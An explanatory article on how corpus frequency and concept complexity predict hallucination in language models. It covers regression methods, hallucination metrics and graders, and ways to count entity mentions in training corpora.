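# Corpus frequency and concept complexity as predictors of hallucination in language models

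## What is being predicted, and from what

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented book title or a wrong date. Models hallucinate far more about some subjects than others, and researchers have looked for properties of a subject that predict these errors.

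Albert Einstein's birthday, 14 March, appears in many encyclopedias, biographies and calendars, and any modern language model can supply it. Few web pages mention the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each invented a different title and gave the wrong year.

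Those models date from spring 2025, but newer models show the same contrast. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested three recent commercial models on 995 of the people with the most-read English Wikipedia articles, and the models recognised 93–99% of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked about much more obscure people, computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) could not reliably name both such a person's subfield and one real paper, system, affiliation or co-author.

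The claim is that language models hallucinate more about things that appear rarely in their training text, and also about things that are complex, meaning that a correct account requires a model to describe, store or infer a great deal. A treaty with twenty signatories and a disputed history is more complex in this sense than the date of a battle. Most research has examined one factor at a time, but *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) put both into one regression.

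### From training text to an answer

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each word in a pretraining corpus, usually a vast collection of web pages, books and code, from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the words that actually followed more probable. A fact repeated in ten thousand documents therefore affects the parameters many times, while a fact found in a single document affects them very few times. Corpus frequency is the number of times an entity, concept or fact appears in the corpus.

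Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a passage plausibly but has not been trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to shape how the model answers and when it abstains, either by declining to answer or by responding "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage abstention, because they award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. On such tests, a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

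Abstention complicates the link between rarity and error, since a model that declines every question about obscure people will not hallucinate about them. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model may refuse a question about an obscure figure but give confident false details about a well-known one because it recognises the name, which can reverse the expected pattern of more errors about rarer subjects.

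When a model answers from its parameters alone, without a search engine or a supplied document, it relies on parametric recall. A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage by giving a model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and asking it to complete the fact. They tested recall with ordinary questions about the same fact, in different wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without an intermediate reasoning step, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. For a strong model, then, a fact's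 rarity on Wikipedia mostly affects recall rather than storage. However, Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, and models may well fail to store more obscure ones more often.

### The long tail

Rare things are the normal case in text. Zipf's law, an empirical regularity of word counts, states that the frequency *n* of a word is roughly proportional to 1/*r*^α, where *r* is the word's rank in order of frequency and α is close to 1. With α exactly 1, the second most common word appears half as often as the most common word, and the third appears a third as often. The Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, follows this pattern loosely:

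| Rank | Word | Actual count | Count under Zipf's law (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 69,971 | 69,971 |
| 2 | of | 36,411 | 34,986 |
| 3 | and | 28,852 | 23,324 |

At the same rate of decline, Zipf's law predicts about 70 occurrences of the word at rank 1,000 and about 7 of the word at rank 10,000. The law is approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three precise versions of it to 31,075 English texts, and the best version passed a standard statistical test of fit for about 40% of them.

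Counts of people, places and organisations are distributed similarly. *KALA* (2022) reports counts for NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. More than 20,000 of its roughly 60,000 entities appear exactly once in the training text, while one entity, CNN, appears about 20,000 times. The many entities that appear only a few times make up the long tail. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) extends the term to niche expertise, languages with little written material, and history that has been little digitised.

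Rarity is also relative. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. Luxembourg is about 65 times rarer than China in this corpus, but still far more common than long-tail entities.

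### Errors of memory, of reasoning and about a supplied document

A model that gets a birthday wrong has made an error of memory, because the date has to be stored and can't be worked out by reasoning. Li describes facts of this kind as incompressible: general knowledge may narrow an institution's founding year to a span of about 500 years, but picking the right year still takes about 9 bits of stored information (2⁹ is 512).

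Other errors have little to do with memory. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3. A lack of documents about the word cannot explain this failure, because the question contained everything the model needed to work out the answer.

Errors about a supplied document are judged against the document rather than the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where they took place according to the text and answers "Paris", it is right about the world but has still hallucinated. *HalluLens* calls this an intrinsic hallucination and reserves "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data. Under this definition, an outdated answer is not a hallucination if it matches the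 training data, though many other researchers would count it as one because it is false.

The distinction matters because a well-known name makes errors of memory less likely but can make unsupported answers more likely. Wang and Song gave models short texts that left out a person's occupation, then asked what the occupation was according to the text. The only valid answer was that the text did not give it. When the person had a celebrity's name, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered with the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the name was invented. Pooling the two kinds of error could make these opposite effects cancel out, so that frequency appears to have no effect.

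A model that answers well from memory may not answer well from a supplied document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on questions answered from memory and on questions whose answers had to stay within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% from documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%.

The claim about corpus frequency is mainly about memory, and the discussion below focuses on memory errors. Complexity concerns both memory and inference, because a complex subject gives a model more to store and often more to infer.

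### Logistic regression

To test the claim, a researcher needs a way to relate the two predictors to an outcome that has only two values: an answer either contains a hallucination or it does not. The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the probability *p* of a hallucination as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2)))

Here x1 measures corpus frequency, x2 measures concept complexity, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The coefficients b0, b1 and b2 are fitted to make the observed hallucinations as probable as possible. Unlike a straight line, the formula keeps *p* between 0 and 1 for any values of the predictors. If the claim is right, b1 is negative and b2 is positive.

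The coefficients are easiest to read in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. Rearranging the formula gives

p / (1 − p) = exp(b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2)

Raising x1 by one unit while x2 stays the same multiplies the odds of hallucination by exp(b1), which is called the odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means that hallucination becomes more likely as the predictor rises, a value below 1 means that it becomes less likely, and a value of 1 means no association.

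The researcher chooses what counts as one unit. Mentions range from one to hundreds of millions, so researchers commonly use the logarithm of the count. With base 10, one unit is a tenfold increase in mentions. As an invented example, suppose that x1 is on this scale, that x2 is the number of standard deviations above average complexity, and that the fitted coefficients are b0 = 1, b1 = −0.7 and b2 = 0.3. The odds ratio is then exp(−0.7), about 0.50, for frequency and exp(0.3), about 1.35, for complexity.

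| Mentions in corpus | Complexity | Odds of hallucination | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | average | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1,000 | average | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1,000 | one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | average | 0.041 | 3.9% |
| 10,000,000 | average | 0.020 | 2.0% |

Every tenfold increase in mentions halves the odds of hallucination, but it does not always halve the probability. From 100 to 1,000 mentions, the probability falls from 40% to 25%, while from one million to ten million it falls from about 4% to about 2%. Odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities only when the event is rare, and hallucinations about obscure subjects are often not rare.

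Putting both predictors into one model makes it possible to estimate how hallucination changes with frequency while complexity stays the same. Much-discussed subjects tend to have long articles with many connections to other subjects, so frequency and complexity can rise together. In a regression on frequency alone, the frequency coefficient would include part of any effect of complexity.

### Correlation, forecast and cause

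A negative b1 with a small p-value is good evidence that frequency and hallucination are associated. We need separate evidence to show that frequency is a useful predictor of which answers will be wrong, or that low frequency causes the errors, though people often treat the same result as evidence for both.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined how well models assign medical terms to their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. The correlation between how often a concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models hallucinated its code was −0.0386, with a p-value of 0.0007. Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this strong in the study's sample, but a straight-line relationship with frequency accounts for only roughly 0.15% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Knowing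 how common a concept is would therefore barely help a hospital decide which codes to check. The discharge summaries are only a proxy for the models' pretraining text, so hallucination may be more strongly linked to frequency in that text.

Forecasts can also fail because some hallucinations cluster on popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated the false answers of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B into those that drew on the model's associations with the subject and those that did not. The associative hallucinations arose mainly on subjects with many Wikipedia page views, as did the correct answers, so popularity could not distinguish the two. But a predictor does not have to cause errors to forecast them. Page views may predict errors quite well, even though models learn nothing from them, because subjects with many views are also written about often.

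Frequency causes hallucination if adding or removing mentions of a fact, with everything else unchanged, would change the hallucination rate. Observed data cannot establish this, because a confounder, a third factor that affects both frequency and errors, may explain the correlation. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on trivia questions rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents in its corpus went from ten to ten thousand. Because questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second, smaller model with and without them. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents and hardly changed on those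 that had few to begin with. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the original correlation, but the study measured accuracy, which a model can lose by abstaining as well as by making things up.

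## How hallucination is measured

To measure hallucination rather than accuracy, researchers have to label whether each answer contains a hallucination, then choose a total to divide the number of hallucinated answers by. The labeling method and the total can each change how strong the effect of frequency appears, and the choice of total can even reverse its direction.

### Matching a reference answer

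The simplest labelling method, exact match, suits short questions with one right answer. A researcher writes down the answer in advance, and a program checks whether the model produced the same string of characters, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects many correct answers. For example, exact match would reject "San Francisco" where the reference is "San Francisco, California", and "Hyong Won Chong" for the name Hyung Won Chung, though *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) lists both as answers a fair grader should accept.

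A study that counts every mismatch with a reference answer as a hallucination will also count "I don't know" as one. If a model abstains more often on obscure subjects, the study will exaggerate the effect of rarity on hallucination.

Word overlap measures the share of words that the answer and the reference have in common, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence can still score well. However, a wrong answer can also score well if only one word is wrong. For example, Wikipedia gives 1970 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, and one model gave 1977. The sentence "Robbie Ryan was born in 1977" shares five of its six words with the correct sentence.

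Overlap is better at detecting an answer that describes the wrong thing altogether. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. The model being tested writes an overview of about 200 words on a person, place or work, including three named facts such as occupation, birthplace and children. A program then scores the overview against a reference description, giving 30% of the weight to shared words and 70% to similarity in meaning. If the score falls below a threshold, the overview counts as a hallucination. Otherwise, further models check the three facts one at a time. They mark both omitted and false facts as incorrect, so the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish omissions from false statements.

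### Grading by another model

Many benchmarks now use a second language model to compare each answer with a reference answer, given the question and written instructions. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade separates abstentions from false answers, which exact match cannot do.

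AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

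A grading model can recognise a paraphrase or a misspelt name, but its grades depend on instructions that are hard to make consistent. The AA-Omniscience instructions require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, yet they accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as partially correct when the reference is 28 million.

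The phrasing of an answer can affect its grade as much as the content. In another example from the instructions, a model is asked who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns and replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the reply is graded as not attempted because it begins by saying the model does not know. If the model had simply answered "Alvin Goldman", it would have been graded incorrect. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore have different hallucination rates because one hedges more.

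The reference answers may contain errors too. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA. GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so faults in the test could account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%.

### The choice of denominator

Once every answer has a grade, there are several ways to turn the grades into a rate. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of abstentions. AA-Omniscience defines its hallucination rate as

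hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct. It therefore measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. Other studies divide the number of false answers by the number of all questions, or of attempted answers only.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about rare entities and 100 about common ones. On the rare entities, it gets 20 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 60. On the common entities, it gets 70 right and 25 wrong and abstains on 5. There are no partially correct answers. The last column of the table gives the odds ratio that a logistic regression on these data would estimate for common entities compared with rare ones.

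| Denominator | Rare entities | Common entities | Odds ratio, common against rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20/100 = 20% | 25/100 = 25% | 1.33 |
| Attempted answers | 20/40 = 50% | 25/95 = 26% | 0.36 |
| Answers that were not correct | 20/80 = 25% | 25/30 = 83% | 15 |

The same 200 answers can thus support opposite conclusions, depending on how the hallucination rate is calculated. The rate is about twice as high for rare entities as for common ones if it is calculated over attempted answers, but more than three times as high for common entities if it is calculated over answers that were not correct. Over all questions, it is slightly higher for common entities.

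All three rates are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the rate per attempted answer. The rate per question shows how often users will encounter a false statement, and the AA-Omniscience rate shows how well a model abstains when it lacks the answer. The AA-Omniscience rate is weak for comparing rare and common subjects because it leaves out correct answers, which is where familiarity helps most. In the example, the model answers many more questions correctly about common entities, which shrinks the denominator from 80 to 30 and raises the rate. A study of frequency should ideally report the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each level of frequency, so that readers can calculate any of the rates.

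The choice of measure can greatly change how models compare. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. But if we exclude partially correct answers, about 56% of GPT-5's attempted answers were wrong, compared with about 58% of Haiku's. Haiku hallucinated far less by the first two measures because it abstained more often.

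Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected or replaced others, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2025. The lowest hallucination rates in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the highest accuracy, 79%.

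Fable 5.2 also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The model must therefore have been wrong on about 12% of questions. Dividing that 12% by the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. The most accurate model thus has a rate about seven times that of LFM3-1.7B. A model that abstained from every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone is not evidence that a model knows much.

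### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography or a report has no single reference answer, so someone has to check its claims. Human fact-checkers can follow a source's whole argument and notice when a summary distorts it, but they are slow. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check ten model-written answers to research questions, which contained just over 120 claims. The work took about ten hours because the students had to understand the cited papers first. They agreed on whether the cited source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases.

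FActScore (Min et al., 2023) measures the share of facts in a text that are supported by a reference collection such as Wikipedia. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and a checker looks for support for each fact in the collection. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee et al., 2025) illustrates the splitting with a sentence from a ChatGPT biography: "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The sentence contains two atomic facts, a true birth date and a false birthplace, so a single label for it would hide that half of it was right.

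The hallucination rate depends on the size of the unit being labelled, so rates from studies that split text differently are hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues split 157 biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT into individual words and short phrases, and labelled 15% of these units as hallucinated. They counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as not hallucinated, which lowers the figure. The rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence and 36% for the last six. People's names had a low rate, probably because the prompt had supplied the person's name.

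FActScore measures only whether the stated facts have support, so a model can score well by stating very little. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured both support and coverage. They asked 20 models for everything they knew about 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, and compared the replies with each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had the highest share of supported statements, 92.8%, but its replies covered only 8.9% of the facts in the reference material. Google's Gemini 3 Flash covered 34.9%, and 64.0% of its statements had support.

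A claim without support may still be true. Across all the models that Giordano and Razniewski tested, the reference text contradicted 11.5% of statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2%. The hallucination rate is 11.5% if only contradicted statements count and 35.7% if all unsupported ones do. Some of the statements in the 24.2% were correct. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata, but the retrieved passages mentioned only Kolkata.

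Automated checkers probably mislabel true claims as unsupported more often when the subject is rare, because there are fewer documents in which to find support. The search method can add to this problem. SAFE, a checker from 2024, runs five web searches for each claim but reads only the short search-result snippets. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may label a true claim as unsupported. Fan and colleagues note that this happens more with niche and technical claims. A study that uses such a checker could therefore report more hallucinations about obscure subjects even if the model were just as accurate about them as about common ones.

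### Looking up citations and code

Some hallucinations are easier to verify because they refer to something that either exists or does not. A checker can search for a cited paper or court case, or look up a software package in the public index that programmers install it from. The coding questions in HalluHard cover three such errors: installing a package that does not exist, importing a function that a real package does not contain (such as "dataframe" from the mathematics package NumPy), and calling a real function with an invented argument. Questions about invented entities do not require a search, because any detailed answer is a hallucination.

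Checking that a cited source exists catches fabricated sources but not false claims about real ones. In one of HalluHard's examples, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues therefore instruct models to cite a source for every factual claim. They check that the source exists, then retrieve its full text to see whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. On this test, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

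For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the checker could extract and verify. The checker extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a model that leaves its least certain claims uncited would appear to hallucinate less than it does. For code, Fan and colleagues grade each response as a whole, because programs rarely contain citations.

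### Longer answers and more chances of error

Grading a response as a whole puts long responses at a disadvantage. If each claim has a probability q of being false, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being hallucinated, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and an answer with fifty has a 92% chance. Errors are not independent, since a model that confuses two people may get several facts wrong at once. If errors cluster, fewer answers contain a hallucination than this calculation predicts, but the probability still rises with length.

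Answer length can distort comparisons of hallucination between well-known and obscure subjects, because models usually make more claims about well-known ones. Suppose a model makes 30 claims about a famous person, each with a 3% chance of being false, and 5 claims about an obscure person, each with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one hallucination is 60% for the answer about the famous person and 41% for the other. Labeling whole answers would therefore make fame appear to increase hallucination, even though each claim about the famous person is less than a third as likely to be false.

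Counting errors per claim removes this effect only if the extra claims in a long answer are as reliable as the rest, and often they are not. When Giordano and Razniewski asked DeepSeek V3.2 for more facts, the share of its statements that were supported fell from 68.6% to between 49% and 55%. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%. A plausible explanation is that models state their highest-confidence facts first, then add lower-confidence ones to reach the requested number.

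The standard prompt in their experiments suggests 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 to 10 for less popular ones. This is reasonable for collecting what a model knows, but it makes answer length depend on popularity. To isolate the effect of frequency, a researcher can instead request the same number of facts about every subject, as Robertson and colleagues do by requesting three.

### How well automated graders agree with people

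Regressions need thousands of labelled answers, so most of the labels have to come from automated graders. To validate a grader, researchers ask people to label a sample of the same answers or claims and count how often the grader's labels match theirs. The table shows results from studies published in 2026.

| Grader | What it decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a cited work exists | 97.0% |
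| Fan and colleagues | Whether the work supports the claim | 87.9% |
| SAFE, as tested by Fan and colleagues | Whether the work supports the claim | 81.8% |
| Robertson and colleagues | Whether an overview matches the subject's description | 79.2% |
| Robertson and colleagues | Whether an answer states a given fact correctly | 87.7% |
| Giordano and Razniewski | Whether text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 80% |

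Graders are better at judging whether something exists than whether a source supports a claim. On the second task, the two students in Fan and colleagues' study agreed 92.5% of the time, and the study's grader, at 87.9%, came fairly close to that human consistency. These samples are small, however. With about 120 claims, the margin of error is around six percentage points either way, so a three-point lead doesn't establish that one grader is better than another.

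A grader can also agree with people most of the time and still be useless. If 90% of the claims in a sample are true, a grader that approves everything will agree with people 90% of the time and never find a hallucination. Testing true and false claims separately is more informative. Giordano and Razniewski gave their grader 7,479 facts extracted from Wikipedia, and it confirmed 91.5% of them. They also made 3,065 altered facts by replacing part of a Wikipedia fact with the corresponding part of a fact about another subject, such as another person's birthplace. The grader accepted only 2.2% of these.

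We can use these two figures to estimate how much the grader would distort a hallucination rate. Suppose that 10% of a model's claims are false. The grader would reject 97.8% of the false claims but also 8.5% of the true ones, giving a measured rate of 0.978 × 10% + 0.085 × 90%, or about 17%. If 40% of the claims were false, the measured rate would be about 44%. The distortion is greatest where hallucination is rare, as we would expect it to be for well-known subjects.

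Even this estimate depends on the grader being equally accurate on all subjects. When Giordano and Razniewski tested the grader on facts extracted from web search results instead of Wikipedia, it confirmed only 56.2%. Some of those facts were irrelevant or badly extracted, but in many cases the search step failed to retrieve the supporting passage. If such failures are more common for obscure subjects, they will bias the frequency coefficient in a regression.

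Graders also change over time. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. Artificial Analysis later replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, and in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Score differences between years may therefore partly reflect the change of grader, unless the same grader labelled both sets of answers.

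## How corpus frequency and concept complexity are measured

A regression needs a label for each answer and the corpus frequency and complexity of each subject. Frequency has a true value, which a program can count if the developer has published the corpus. Each researcher has to choose what to count as a measure of complexity, because it has no such value.

### Counting a string in a trillion-token corpus

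A suffix array lets a program count names in a corpus without rereading the whole corpus for every new batch of names. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end, so the word "banana" has six suffixes. The program sorts the corpus's suffixes alphabetically once and stores their starting positions in that order.

| Place in sorted list | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
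| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | ana | 4 |
| 3 | anana | 2 |
| 4 | banana | 1 |
| 5 | na | 5 |
| 6 | nana | 3 |

Every occurrence of a string is the start of some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count "an", the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it, which are at places 2 and 3, so the count is 2. It finds each one by binary search, which checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, each search of a trillion suffixes takes about 40 steps, no matter how often the string occurs.

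In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took about two days to build on one machine and filled 10 terabytes of disk. The index returned the count of any string in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

The main drawback is that the index is 3.5 times the size of the tokenised text. An FM-index is smaller because it stores a compressed rearrangement of the text and only a sample of the starting positions; the other positions are computed when needed. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text this way, and the index was 44% as large as the text. Counting is slower, but takes at most 0.4 seconds for a short string. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues,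 2025) compared an FM-index with a plain scan of Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus used to train the open OLMo models. Counting 100 entities took 20 hours with the scan and 20 minutes with the index.

Some researchers measure how often a question's wording appears in a corpus, rather than how often a name does. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) splits each question into overlapping runs of one to five tokens (n-grams) and averages their counts in RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. This method needs no list of entities, so it also works for questions that name none, such as who said "I think, therefore I am".

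However, a single common run can dominate the average. One of Zhang and colleagues' example questions asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on 21 February 1848. They list counts for five three-token runs from the question. The word "Manifesto", which is three tokens long, accounts for 94% of the combined count, so the average mostly reflects how often people write about manifestos of any kind.

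### From strings to entities

The number of times a name appears in a corpus can differ from the number of times an entity is mentioned, because an entity can have several names and several entities can share one. He and colleagues first tried software that recognises names in running text, but the fast versions were imprecise and the accurate ones were too slow for a corpus of this size. They instead took every English name listed for each entity in Wikidata5M, a subset of the public database Wikidata, and added up how often those names appeared in the corpus. About two-thirds of the entities had fewer than 1,000 occurrences, and about 5% had more than 100,000.

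Adding up the counts for an entity's different names can count the same mention twice. For example, each occurrence of "Barack Obama" also contains "Obama", so it is counted under both names. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) uses queries that handle such overlaps.

Shared names are harder to handle because a search for "Luxembourg" finds the country, its capital city, a Belgian province and a garden in Paris. Mozafari and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to remove any alias that commonly refers to something else, such as "us" for the United States. This prevents false matches but also discards real mentions, so it undercounts entities that people usually call by an ambiguous name.

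Entity linking tries to identify which entity each mention in a document refers to. A program finds a possible name, lists the entities it could refer to, and chooses the one that best fits the surrounding words. It then adds one to that entity's document count, however many times the document repeats the name. Kandpal and colleagues used this method to produce the document counts for their trivia results.

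Most linking programs also take into account how well known each candidate is. The textbook *Machine Knowledge* (2020) explains that this has to depend on the name as well as the entity: "Trump" most likely means Donald Trump, but "Donald" more likely means Donald Duck. The usual way to estimate these likelihoods is to count how often Wikipedia's editors link each name to each article. Favoring the likelier candidate improves accuracy overall, but it probably shifts some mentions of little-known people to celebrities with the same name. Entity linking may therefore undercount some of the rare entities that matter most to a study of hallucination.

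### Counting a fact instead of its subject

Even an exact count of an entity's mentions does not show how often the corpus states a particular fact about it. Thousands of documents may cite a scientist's papers while only two or three give the scientist's birthday. A study that uses the number of mentions of the scientist to estimate how often each fact appears will treat the birthday as well documented.

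Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about various people and tools, and counted a model as recognising one only if it stated a specific, true fact that was not in the question. They found that 78% of the models recognised Tianshou, a programming library, but only 22% recognised its creator, Jiayi Weng. Answers about well-known tools also often left out the creator. Li and Shi conclude that the corpus contains far more discussion of such tools than of the people who made them. If so, counting mentions of Tianshou would greatly overstate how often a model had read who made it.

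A better measure for a question is the number of documents that contain both the subject and the answer. For "Where was Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues count documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This is closer to counting statements of the fact, but a guide to Florence's museums may mention Dante without saying where he was born, so the count is too high for pairs that appear together for many reasons. It can also be too low, since a document may refer to the answer only indirectly, as "the poet's native city".

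### Frequency proxies

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their corpora, so studies of these models need a proxy for frequency. The closest proxy to a real count is the number of mentions in Wikipedia, which most pretraining corpora include. Du and colleagues used it because they consider Wikipedia the main place where entities and concepts are described. He and colleagues note, however, that such sources typically make up less than 10% of the training data, and the rest can have a different emphasis. In Zhang and colleagues' counts, the string "21, 1848" appears 96 times in Wikipedia and "on Feb 21" only 15 times, but across the whole corpus the first appears 4,649 times and the second 28,923 times. A likely reason is that Wikipedia covers a lot of history and its articles spell out months in full, while many web pages show an abbreviated posting date.

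Page views are easy to obtain, but they measure what people want to read now. *Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend* (2015) found an average correlation of 0.72 between monthly page views and web searches for articles with more than 1,000 views a day. When a subject enters the news, its views rise immediately, but a model trained the year before has seen none of the new text. Mozafari and colleagues therefore stopped counting views at the end of 2024, when their corpus ends. They could not start before July 2015, when the public record of views begins.

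The pattern of page views over time matters as well as the total. Li and Shi examined 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and found that peak page views were a much better predictor of whether models recognised an event than how long interest lasted. They attribute this to journalists and others writing most of the documents at the peak, while later readers add views but little text. If so, total views would overstate the amount of training text about subjects with a small but steady readership.

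Links from other Wikipedia articles depend less on the news. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) used a related measure, the number of database facts that point to an entity, and found that it correlated positively with Wikipedia mentions and page views. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026) reports that most articles have fewer than 100 incoming links, while a few have more than 1,000. Links partly reflect how editors organise Wikipedia. A navigation box that lists every village in a district gives each village a link from all the others, even if nobody outside the district writes about it.

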